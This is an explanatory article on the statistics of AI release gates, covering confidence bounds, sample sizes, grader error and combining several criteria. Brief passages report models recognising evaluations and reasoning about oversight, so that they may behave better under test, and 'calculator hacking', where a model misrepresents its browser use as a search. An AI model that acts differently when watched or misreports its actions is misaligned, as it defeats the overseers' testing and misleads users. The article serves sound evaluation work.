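# Combining several test results into one AI release decision at a stated confidence level

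## Release criteria, wrong decisions and confidence levels

An AI release decision is a developer's choice, after testing, to put an AI system into use or hold it back. Developers rarely base this choice on one test. A customer-service assistant may have to be accurate, quick, hard to trick and careful with private data, each of which needs its own test. Each test has a limited number of trials, so its result is somewhat uncertain, but the developer must still make a single yes-or-no decision. Factories and measurement laboratories faced this problem long before AI developers did, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from them.

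A *release criterion* is a condition that a system must meet before release, for example that it invents a source in fewer than 1 percent of its answers. The *threshold* is the value that separates passing from failing, here 1 percent. A *release gate* is the rule for deciding from the test results whether to release the system or hold it.

The criterion concerns the system's true failure rate, which testers can only estimate from a score on a finite set of cases. The "true rate" can mean the rate on the questions in the test or the rate on the much larger pool of questions that the test represents. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that AI evaluators who simply average their question scores may not make clear which of the two they are estimating. A release criterion is nearly always about the larger pool, since users will also ask questions that are not in the test.

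### A gate that compares plain scores

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a working gate of the simplest kind. The gate tested an assistant for marketing analysts, built from eight specialised AI agents that pass work to one another. Whenever a developer merged new code, a script ran the assistant on a set of questions, some drawn from real use inside the company and some written to trick it, and then computed five scores.

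| Dimension | What the score measures | Threshold | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of tests with no detected issue | At least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Research context preservation | Share of multi-turn research tests in which the assistant kept track of the conversation | At least 90% | 100% throughout |
| Latency | Response time that 95% of tests stay within | Under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
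| Safety | Share of safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96–100% |
| Evidence coverage | Share of answers needing outside sources that cite one | At least 80% | 50–100% |

(The 95 in the latency row is a percentile and has nothing to do with confidence.)

The gate has three possible verdicts. PROMOTE requires all five scores to reach their thresholds. ROLLBACK applies if any score falls below 70 percent of its threshold, which for evidence coverage means below 56 percent. HOLD covers the misses in between, and engineers then examine the build more closely. Over four weeks, the 38 runs produced 36 PROMOTE verdicts, two ROLLBACKs and no HOLDs. Both ROLLBACKs came in the first two runs, when evidence coverage was 50 percent. When Maiorano recomputed the verdicts without evidence coverage, all 38 runs passed.

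The thresholds came partly from what users would tolerate and partly from what the assistant could already do. In internal trials, people gave up on responses that took longer than 15 seconds. The 80 percent threshold for task success was set 12 to 15 points below the level that earlier builds had reached, so that ordinary variation would not stop a release.

The gate makes no allowance for chance. Nine runs scored 96 percent on safety against a threshold of 95 percent, and all nine received a PROMOTE decision. The gate applies the same rule regardless of the number of tests, although the suites ranged from 13 to 133 tests, and in a 13-test suite one failure changes the task success score by nearly eight points. Maiorano reports 95 percent confidence intervals, such as 96.8 to 97.4 percent for safety, but these describe the average over all 38 runs and are of very little use to an engineer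 deciding about a particular build.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a safety suite has 100 independent tests and the release criterion is a true pass rate of at least 95 percent. An assistant with a true pass rate of 94 percent will still score 95 or better about 44 percent of the time, according to the binomial distribution. Releasing it on the basis of that score is a *false release*, because it does not meet the criterion. An assistant with a true pass rate of 96 percent will score below 95 about 21 percent of the time, and holding it back is a *false rejection*.

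Quality inspectors call the chance of a false release the consumer's risk and the chance of a false rejection the producer's risk, after the party harmed by each error. Statisticians call the errors Type I and Type II, but which is which depends on the starting assumption. If a developer presumes that a system fails its criteria until testing shows otherwise, false release is the Type I error and false rejection is the Type II error. Factory inspection usually presumes that the batch is good, so a McGraw Hill textbook glossary lists consumer's risk as a Type II error.

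OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body that harmonises rules for instruments such as grocery scales, calls comparing a score alone with a threshold "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", because buyer and seller both bear the risk of a wrong decision. When the measured value is right at the limit, accepting and rejecting each have about a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

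The usual remedy is a *guard band*, a margin between the limit an item's true value must meet and the stricter limit its measured value must meet. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, a margin of twice the standard uncertainty (the typical size of the error) keeps the probability that an accepted item is bad to at most 2.3 percent, according to OIML. However, the margin also causes more good items to fail, because reducing either kind of wrong decision increases the other for a given quality of measurement.

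The margin can also go on the other side of the limit. In the guide's speeding example, a police radar has an uncertainty of 2 percent and the speed limit is 100 km/h. An officer who wants a 99.9 percent probability that the driver broke the limit should write a ticket only when the radar shows about 107 km/h or more. This lets some speeders go to avoid fining innocent drivers. A developer worried about harm will generally want the opposite, accepting some false rejections to make false releases rare. The guide leaves the size of the margin to others as a business or policy decision.

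### What "95 percent confident" means

A *confidence level* is how often a procedure's statements would be true if the testing were repeated many times. Suppose a developer runs a test, computes a number U from the results by a fixed rule, and states that the true failure rate is at most U. If statements made this way are true in at least 95 percent of repetitions, whatever the true rate is, then U is a 95 percent *upper confidence bound*.

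The developer releases only if the bound U is below the threshold of 1 percent. If the true failure rate is 1 percent or more, a release can happen only when U is below the true rate. At 95 percent confidence, this happens in at most 5 percent of repetitions. So for a single criterion, the chance of a false release is at most 5 percent.

Requiring the lower confidence bound to reach a target is stricter than requiring the score itself to reach it. In *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents for business use, an agent setting qualified only if the 95 percent lower confidence bound on its reliability reached the target. When tuning left no margin above the target, only 46 percent of settings qualified on new data, compared with 95 percent when it left a margin.

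A *posterior probability*, by contrast, is the probability that a claim is true given the test results and what one believed before them. Those prior beliefs can change it a great deal. For example, a release gate might pass 5 percent of bad systems and 90 percent of good ones. If a developer submits 1,000 candidates of which 100 are bad, 5 bad systems and 810 good ones pass, so a released system has a 0.6 percent probability of being bad. If 900 of the 1,000 are bad, 45 bad systems and 90 good ones pass, so a third of the released systems are bad. The gate's false release rate is 5 percent in both cases. OIML distinguishes "consumer's risk", the probability that a non-conforming item will be accepted, from "specific consumer's risk", the probability that a particular accepted item is non-conforming.

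In ordinary English, "we are 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent" sounds like a posterior probability, as if one would bet on this system at 19 to 1. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, trace this misreading to a confusion between what one knows before seeing the data and what one knows afterwards. Before the test, the procedure has a 95 percent chance of producing a true statement, but once the test is done, the particular statement it produced is either true or false.

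The simplest illustration from Morey and colleagues is a deliberately silly procedure for estimating an average from two measurements. If the first measurement is larger than the second, the procedure gives an interval containing every number; otherwise it gives an empty interval. The interval contains the true average in half of all repetitions, so this is a valid 50 percent confidence procedure. But anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it contains the average, so quoting 50 percent at that point would be absurd. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether a 95 percent interval, once calculated, has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value. Morey and colleagues quote his answer, which was "obviously in the negative".

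Few people interpret a confidence level correctly. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found the misreading in every group, including people who teach statistics. In one of those studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers read that a professor had found a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4. They then judged six false statements about it, including that "we can be 95% confident" that the true mean lies in that range. About 2 percent of the participants rejected all six, and those with more experience did no better. The test was strict, and statisticians still disagree about some of the wordings. But in another of the reviewed studies, the examiners themselves had marked as the best available answer a statement that treated the confidence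 level as the probability that the true value lies in the interval.

AI evaluations also word confidence statements in ways that can be read as probabilities. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which compares language models with people on detective-style reasoning, puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance and adds, more cautiously, that "we are 95% confident that it is at the 86th percentile or higher". The 95% comes from a confidence interval based on 37 questions and five human participants, but a reader could understandably take it as a probability about GPT-5. Even the OIML guide uses "95 % level of confidence" for the calculated probability that an item conforms.

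Turning a test result into a posterior probability requires a *prior distribution*, which sets out how plausible each possible failure rate was before the test. In simple problems, with a prior that favours no particular value, the two calculations can give nearly the same number, which may be why so many people never notice the difference. They give different numbers when earlier evidence is strong, as with the two developers above.

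Neither number accounts for faulty measurement. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, stresses that the 95 percent holds only if all the assumptions behind the interval are correct. One of these assumptions is that the answers were scored correctly. Maiorano had a second AI model re-mark 40 test answers that the automatic scoring had accepted. The second model rejected nine, some because they described product features that do not exist. Adding more questions scored the same way would narrow the interval without correcting such scoring errors.

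Some gates use posterior probabilities. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, built one for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. Its statistical part calculates the posterior probability that a new version's pass rate is more than 3 percentage points below the current version's. If that probability is too high, it holds the release for human review or blocks it outright. They tested the gate on simulated systems, where the true pass rates are known and false releases can be counted. When the new version was 5 points worse, a gate comparing plain scores released it in 29 to 42 percent of trials, depending on the number of test cases, and the posterior gate released it in 22 to 35 percent.

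The stricter gate also stopped 24 to 49 percent of unchanged versions, compared with 18 to 44 percent for plain scores. With the cut-off for review raised from a posterior probability of 40 percent to 50 percent, the posterior gate released 30 to 44 percent of the worsened versions and lost its advantage. The improvement came from the stricter cut-off, as with a guard band, and not from the switch to posterior probabilities itself. Even with the stricter cut-off and 200 test cases, the gate released more than a fifth of the worsened versions, far above a 5 percent false release rate.

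### Ten criteria and one decision

The discussion so far covers one criterion, or one comparison, at a time. Suppose an AI assistant has ten mandatory release criteria. Each requires that one kind of failure, such as inventing a source, revealing private data or obeying an instruction hidden in a document, occur in under 1 percent of cases. The developer wants 95 percent confidence on every criterion, so the 95 percent upper confidence bound on each failure rate must be below 1 percent. This takes about 300 test cases per criterion, even with no failures. The developer holds the release if the assistant misses even one criterion.

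Suppose the assistant passes all ten. How confident may the developer be in the release?

When an assistant must meet ten criteria, each at 95 percent confidence, the confidence level for the whole release decision could be given as 95 percent or as about 60 percent. The lower figure is 0.95 to the tenth power (0.599), which is the probability that ten independent statements are all true if each is true 95 percent of the time. If 60 percent is right, a developer who wants 95 percent for the whole release has to demand about 99.5 percent on every criterion and pay for the additional testing, which would give more protection than the developer wanted if 95 percent is right. The right figure depends on whether it is meant to describe how often the gate releases an assistant that it should have held, how often all ten bounds are true at once, or how probable it is that this particular assistant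 meets all ten criteria.

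## Testing one criterion at a stated confidence level

A developer needs to know what one passed test establishes before combining the results of several. Suppose the criterion is that an assistant invents a source in fewer than 1 percent of its answers. A tester draws questions at random from the kind users ask, runs each one once and counts the failures. The developer should release the assistant only if an assistant that fails 1 percent of the time or more would be unlikely to produce so few failures.

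### Sample sizes when failures are rare

If the true failure rate is p and the answers are independent, the probability of n answers without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This is 0.99^n at a failure rate of 1 percent and smaller at any higher rate. A gate that releases after n answers without a failure therefore has a false release rate of at most 0.99^n, which must be no more than 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. Since 0.99^298 is 0.05004 and 0.99^299 is 0.0495, the smallest sufficient test has 299 cases.

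A single failure is enough to fail this test, and good assistants sometimes fail. A longer test can allow for that. The probability of at most k failures in n answers is the sum of C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) for i from 0 to k, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i answers fail. Setting p to 1 percent and looking for the smallest n that brings the sum down to 0.05 gives these plans:

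| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% | 5% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% | 5% |

All four plans limit false releases equally well. Testing more cases reduces false rejections, but an assistant with a true rate of 0.5 percent, well within the criterion, still fails the longest plan more than half the time.

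The tester has to choose the plan before the test. Someone who starts with 299 cases, sees one failure and then runs another 174 to reach 473 gives a bad assistant two chances to pass. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, this procedure's false release rate is about 7.6 percent.

The same calculation run backwards gives an upper confidence bound. For 95 percent confidence, the tester finds the failure rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have a 5 percent probability. This is called the exact bound, or the Clopper-Pearson bound. With no failures in n cases, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Under this "rule of three", 300 clean cases put the failure rate below about 1 percent, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1 percent. At 90 percent confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, so *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software for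 a simulated robot, needs only about 45 clean runs to certify a failure rate below 5 percent at that level.

For rarer failures, a clean result on a typical public test set is weak evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how weak for sets of harmful requests used to test whether a model will comply. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73 percent chance of passing all 313 StrongREJECT prompts and a 59 percent chance of passing all 520 AdvBench prompts. Reducing that chance below 5 percent takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest set reviewed has 2,100. A clean result still supports an upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence, which is 0.57 percent for 520 prompts and 0.14 percent for 2,100.

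### Scores close to the threshold

A system that misses a criterion can still score on the right side of the threshold by chance, and ruling this out takes far more cases when the score is close to the threshold. If the observed rate is 0.5 percent, about 1,200 cases bring the 95 percent upper bound below 1 percent. If it is 0.9 percent, the tester needs roughly 26,000. *CORE-RL* also warns that the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed rate approaches the threshold.

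A medical example shows how often this kind of near miss happens. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that diagnoses patients and passes doubtful cases to a doctor. The study required at least 95 percent of the diagnoses accepted without review to be correct. Among 599 patients with acute abdominal pain, the agent accepted half of its diagnoses, and 96.67 percent of those were correct.

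The agent scored 96.67 percent, above the required 95 percent. The researchers then divided the patients at random 200 times, each time using 300 patients to decide whether the agent qualified. The lower confidence bound reached 95 percent in only 35 of the 200 divisions, because a score of 96.67 percent on about 150 accepted diagnoses has a lower bound of roughly 93.3 percent. When the agent repeated each consultation five times and gave the consensus diagnosis, its score rose to 99 percent and it qualified in nearly every division.

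### Exact, Wilson and normal-approximation bounds

Many AI evaluations use a simpler formula than the exact bound. It takes the observed failure rate and adds a multiple of its standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate. For a one-sided 95 percent bound the multiple is 1.645. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a normal distribution. The Wilson bound, from 1927, also uses the normal distribution but calculates the standard error at the bound itself instead of at the observed rate. The three methods give quite different 95 percent upper bounds when failures are few:

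| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 50 | 0% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| 1 failure in 50 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 0 failures in 300 | 0% | 0.89% | 0.99% |
| 1 failure in 300 | 0.88% | 1.48% | 1.57% |

With no failures, the normal approximation gives an upper bound of zero, however small the test. With one failure, the bound is still too low. In a 300-case test with a threshold of 1 percent, a gate that uses this approximation will release an assistant after either zero or one failure. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 percent therefore has a 20 percent chance of being released, while the developer would believe the chance was 5 percent.

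Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, normal-approximation intervals labelled 95 percent contained the true value 92.5 percent of the time. The accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, so most were far from the extremes, where the method is worst. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, included more pass rates near the extremes, with a range of 2 to 98 percent. The normal-approximation intervals then contained the true value 91.3 percent of the time with 100 questions and 69.1 percent with 15. The Wilson intervals contained it between 94.6 and 96 percent of the time at every test size. In the least favourable setting, the normal-approximation interval contained the true value 16.6 percent of the time, the Wilson interval 90.8 percent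 and the exact interval 95 percent.

Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, picks the Wilson interval automatically for pass-or-fail results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it too, or a Bayesian interval, because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. They are right for general reporting, where an interval that is correct on average is good enough. A release gate has a harder job, since it has to limit false releases for an assistant right at the threshold. The one-sided Wilson bound falls below 1 percent after 268 clean cases, and an assistant with a true rate of 1 percent gets through 268 cases cleanly 6.8 percent of the time. The exact method costs 31 more cases and keeps the rate under 5 percent. (A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible needs 298, one fewer than the exact method.)

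The choice of interval method makes little difference for common outcomes in larger samples. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a model finds 264 of 300 items. The normal approximation gives an interval of 84.3 to 91.7 percent, and Wilson's method gives 83.8 to 91.2 percent.

Official guidance does not yet settle which method to use. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft guide that was open for comment until 31 March 2026. According to Arawjo, the draft calls for evaluators to report confidence intervals, but practitioners with small test sets or AI graders have no recommended way to calculate them.

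### Clustered questions and repeated runs

These bounds assume independent answers. Questions about the same document are not independent, because an assistant that misreads the document may get several wrong. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. If n questions come in groups of m and the results within a group have correlation ρ, the effective size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose a tester writes five questions about each of 60 documents and the correlation is 0.5. The 300 questions then give about as much information as 100 independent ones. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 percent instead of 1 percent.

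*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a case in which the upper bound depended on how results were counted. The study checked how often an automated evaluation procedure detects a fault signal where there is none. It found no false detections in 20 physical components, which gives a 95 percent upper bound of 13.9 percent on the false detection rate. Counting each component separately under each test regime gives 54 results and a bound of 5.4 percent, but those results come from the same 20 components, and the study bases its safety claim on the count of 20.

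The usual correction for clusters adjusts the standard error in the normal approximation, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the resulting intervals were still too narrow on small tests. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own difficulty was reliable at every sample size.

Running each question several times creates clusters too. Arawjo measured a median correlation of about 0.75 between runs of the same question in real benchmark data. At that level, 100 questions run five times each give about as much information as 125 independent cases, and more runs could never raise that number above 133. Extra runs add little because they can repeat the same errors. On a different collection of 225 cases, Qiu and colleagues' agent got 31 wrong in all five runs.

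NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, finds that some pairs of models differ significantly in accuracy on a benchmark's own questions but not on the larger pool of similar questions. Running the benchmark more times makes both accuracy estimates more precise, but it cannot show how a model would do on questions outside the benchmark. NIST suggests statistical models that separate the variation between questions from the variation between runs of the same question. In tests on 22 language models, these often gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions about the data.

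### Errors in grading

Adding test cases does not correct grading errors and can make a false release more likely. Suppose an assistant's true failure rate is 1.2 percent, which is high enough that the gate should hold it, and the grader misses half of all failures. The test then records failures at a rate of 0.6 percent. With 299 cases and no failures allowed, the gate wrongly releases the assistant 17 percent of the time. If the number of allowed failures is raised to match the number of cases, the gate wrongly releases it about 73 percent of the time with 3,000 cases and almost always with 10,000.

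Most large evaluations use a language model to grade responses. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models grade 141 responses from the AILuminate safety test. Each model graded every response repeatedly, with five versions of the instructions and three randomness settings. Disagreement between graders about particular responses accounted for 43.9 percent of the variation in the results. The wording of the instructions and the randomness setting each contributed under 5 percent. Nominal 95 percent confidence intervals that ignored all these sources contained the right value about 80 percent of the time.

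Disagreement about particular responses partly averages out in a larger test. Messing estimates that doubling the number of responses would cut the variance by 39 percent. A larger test does not correct for a grader that is too lenient overall, so in Messing's simulations ordinary confidence intervals became less reliable as the number of questions grew. Using three graders and three versions of the instructions halved the standard error, though mistakes that the graders share do not show up as disagreement.

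Human labels can expose such mistakes. In prediction-powered inference, the method that Arawjo recommends, the grader marks every answer and people also mark a random sample. The average difference between the grader's marks and people's marks in that sample is then used to correct the grader's overall result. Arawjo warns that the grader's usual agreement with people is not a good reason to skip this step. When comparing two systems on a five-point scale, the risk of finding a nonexistent difference was highest when agreement between the grader and people was "almost perfect", at around 0.8 to 0.9 on common measures. For pass-or-fail grades, higher agreement lowered the risk but never removed it.

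When failures are rare, the correction requires people to check many answers. In the example above, failures that the grader misses make up 0.6 percent of all answers, so people who check a random 200 answers will find no missed failures 30 percent of the time. To correct a failure rate near 1 percent, the human sample has to be nearly as large as the test itself. If the test has only 299 answers, it may take less work to have people check them all.

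### Test prompts and real use

A correctly graded test can still use the wrong questions. OpenAI tests new models on Challenging Prompts, which are messages from real users that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares the results with the models' later behavior in ChatGPT. None of the four GPT-5-series models studied produced any extremist content on these prompts, but in real use the rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. For help with non-violent crime, the failure rate on the Challenging Prompts fell from 7.7 percent to zero with GPT-5.4, while the rate in use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. Hard prompts are good for finding weaknesses, but the score on them doesn't estimate how often users will meet a failure.

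Some criteria require that a system lack a dangerous ability, and a test of these has to draw the ability out if it exists, which evaluators call elicitation. A model may fail a task because of an awkward prompt or a missing tool, and the tester will then wrongly record the ability as absent. Messing cites research in which changing only the prompt's format moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Running more questions in the same poor format would only give a tighter bound on performance in that format, which may understate the model's ability. Old prompts have a similar weakness because people wrote them for less capable systems. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that conversations with an earlier model may not bring out risks that come from a new model's abilities.

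Models can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. Often the format, such as an exam-style question, revealed the test. The model's written reasoning suggests that recognising a test sometimes affects its behaviour, though it does not have to. In tests for scheming and for gaming the scoring, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62 to 76 percent of samples, compared with 0.12 percent of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will underestimate its failure rate in real use, however large the sample.

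### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues' method, which OpenAI published in July 2026, uses real conversations to try to avoid unrepresentative prompts and tests that the model can recognise. They take conversations that users had with the current model and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The candidate model then writes the next reply in an environment that imitates the real product. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader with fixed instructions counts the known kinds. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that contain it. After release, the same grader counts misbehaviour in real traffic, so the team can check the forecast.

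The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. It left out business customers, coding products and conversations with attached files. The grader tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour:

- Eleven concern harmful content or harmful ways of dealing with users. They are harassment, hate, extremism, violence, violent wrongdoing, non-violent wrongdoing, self-harm, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional dependence.
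- Nine concern honesty and alignment. They include inventing facts, lying about the results of tools, hiding uncertainty, claiming to have finished work and asking for needless confirmation.

For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates, though it had improved the method after the model's release. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted rate was generally within a factor of two to five of the real one. Among harmful-content categories whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for Challenging Prompts.

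However, the simulation was only about as accurate overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It was more useful where behaviour had changed substantially, and those are the cases that matter most for a release gate to catch. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8.

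The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large fall when the rate tripled. The method did better at discovering the behaviour. The team's retrospective audit of GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared, showed that the method would have found it before release.

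To find the causes of such errors, the team ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from the model's own deployment. Since these were the right conversations, any remaining difference from the real rate must come mainly from the imitation environment. Comparing this run with the original forecast shows the effect of using older conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that the main fault was a difference between its software for generating replies and its production software, and says it has since fixed this.

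Reproducing tools remains difficult, particularly for agents that edit files or use the internet. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 internal coding sessions, the team used another model to imitate the tools' responses. A GPT-5.4 judge then tried to identify the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. With a basic imitation, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. The rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

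Using older conversations had less effect for GPT-5.4, but it still made forecasts less accurate. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. A single model's misbehaviour rates also often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. The "true failure rate" in a release criterion is therefore an average over some period, which the developer has to specify.

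The checks after release do not validate the grader. The study uses the same grader before and after release, so if it misses half of all invented facts, it would miss them both times and the forecast could still look very accurate. Sample size also limits what the method can find. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

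For calculator hacking, the confidence interval would not have revealed the forecast's error. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, it came from about three cases, and the exact 95 percent upper bound is 3.9 per 100,000. A developer with a threshold of 10 per 100,000 would have released the model, but the real rate was 35.2, three and a half times the threshold. The forecast for invented facts used far more cases, about 250 on the same assumption. Its upper bound is about 141 per 100,000, and the real rate was 322. A developer could widen these bounds to allow for past forecasting errors. Multiplying them by five, the upper end of the usual range, would have covered the real rate for invented facts, but would have raised the bound for calculator hacking only to about 19, still well below the real rate.

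## Requiring every criterion to pass

An *all-must-pass rule* releases a system only if it passes a separate test on every criterion. This rule applies to the assistant with ten mandatory criteria. Each of the ten tests can pass an unacceptable assistant up to 5 percent of the time, and the rule as a whole also releases an unacceptable assistant at most 5 percent of the time. The right confidence level is therefore 95 percent if it is meant to describe how reliably the rule blocks unacceptable assistants. False rejections, however, become more common with every added criterion.

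### Berger's theorem

Suppose each criterion has its own test, and a system that misses the criterion has a probability of at most α of passing that test. If release requires passing every test, a system that misses one or more criteria has a probability of at most α of being released. Berger (1980; journal version 1982) proved this in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for factory products that have to meet several quality standards.

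The proof is short. Take any system that the gate should hold. It misses at least one criterion, say criterion j. The gate releases it only if it passes all K tests, and passing all of them cannot be more likely than passing test j alone. Therefore

P(release) = P(pass tests 1, 2, …, K) ≤ P(pass test j) ≤ α.

The tests do not have to be independent, because the proof does not multiply probabilities. The limit still holds if the tests use the same prompts or are run on the same day. Statisticians call this rule an intersection-union test because the set of unacceptable systems is the union of the sets that miss each criterion, and the results that lead to release are the intersection of the ten passes.

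Berger's example is an upholstery fabric with nine standards, including a breaking strength of at least 50 pounds and resistance to fire. Some of the measurements are continuous, others are counts of samples that pass, and several are likely to be correlated. A realistic statistical model of all nine together would be very difficult to build, but the inspector only needs a sound test for each standard. Similarly, an AI developer whose criteria include both response times and failure counts only needs a sound test for each criterion.

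The upper limit on the gate's false release rate is the highest false release rate among its tests. If nine tests have a rate of 1 percent and the tenth has a rate of 20 percent, the gate's limit is 20 percent. Grading errors carry over in the same way. The lenient grader in the earlier example gave an unacceptable assistant a 17 percent chance of passing one test. If that assistant is excellent on the other nine criteria, the gate will also release it 17 percent of the time.

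Each test also has to require significant evidence that the system meets the criterion. Some gates do the reverse and hold a system only if there is significant evidence that it misses the criterion. With 299 cases, a threshold of 1 percent and a 5 percent significance level, such a gate would hold an assistant after seven or more failures. An assistant that fails 2 percent of the time, twice the threshold, would pass about 61 percent of the time. Under the rule that allows no failures, it would pass 0.24 percent of the time. Berger's theorem gives no useful protection for the reversed kind of test, because an unacceptable system's chance of passing could be almost any value.

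### The worst case

The chance of release reaches the 5 percent limit when an unacceptable assistant is right at the threshold on one criterion and excellent on all the others. The table shows the chance of release for several unacceptable assistants, assuming 299 cases per criterion, no allowed failures and independent results.

| True failure rates | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| 1% on one criterion, 0% on nine | 5.0% |
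| 1% on one criterion, 0.1% on nine | 0.34% |
| 1% on two criteria, 0% on eight | 0.25% |
| 2% on one criterion, 0% on nine | 0.24% |
| 1% on all ten | About 1 in 11 trillion |

Most unacceptable assistants have much less than a 5 percent chance of release. An assistant with many faults can fail the test for any of them, and one with a single large fault will usually fail the test for it. The chance of release is highest for an otherwise excellent assistant with a single fault just large enough to make it unacceptable.

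Berger proved that for one-sided standards, such as a minimum strength or a maximum failure rate, the worst-case false release rate can get arbitrarily close to α, so this bound cannot be improved without changing the tests. The exception is a standard with both an upper and a lower limit, such as a requirement that the fabric shrink by at most 5 percent and stretch by at most 2 percent. Even an ideal fabric can fail a test of this requirement, so the gate's false release rate may stay below α.

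### Why the individual tests cannot be relaxed

Most unacceptable systems have such a small chance of release that a developer might propose making each test easier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has considered similar proposals for drug trials. It sometimes requires a drug to improve two outcomes, called co-primary endpoints. For example, a migraine treatment may have to relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. FDA's guidance for drugs and biological products, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), requires no correction to the false-positive rate of each test, because the drug succeeds only if it passes both. It also rejects raising that rate from 5 percent to 6 or 7 percent to offset the difficulty of passing both tests, because a looser test would weaken the evidence on each outcome.

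The economists Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) object in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”* that a drug with no effect on either of two independent outcomes passes both tests at the 2.5 percent level only 0.0625 percent of the time. Each test could use a level of about 15.8 percent, the square root of 2.5 percent, and such a drug would still pass both only 2.5 percent of the time, while useful drugs would pass far more often. They acknowledge that the right level would depend on how strongly the tests are correlated.

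Niehaus and colleagues' calculation covers only drugs that fail on both outcomes. A drug that reliably cures headaches but does nothing for nausea would pass the first test almost every time and the second 15.8 percent of the time, so regulators would wrongly approve it about that often. With ten criteria, the same reasoning would let each test have a false release rate of 74 percent, since 0.74 to the tenth power is about 5 percent. An assistant with nine excellent scores and one fault at the threshold would then pass the gate 74 percent of the time. The adjustment is safe only if a system that misses one criterion is sure to miss the others as well, and developers set separate criteria because they do not expect that.

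### When one success is enough

If a system needs to pass only one of several tests, each added test raises the chance of a wrong release. For example, a developer might release an update if it improves at least one of ten quality scores. An update that improves none of them then has ten chances to look like an improvement. According to FDA, if a drug is tested on two independent outcomes at the 2.5 percent level, and either is enough for approval, the chance of wrongly finding a benefit is about 5 percent. With ten outcomes, it is about 22 percent.

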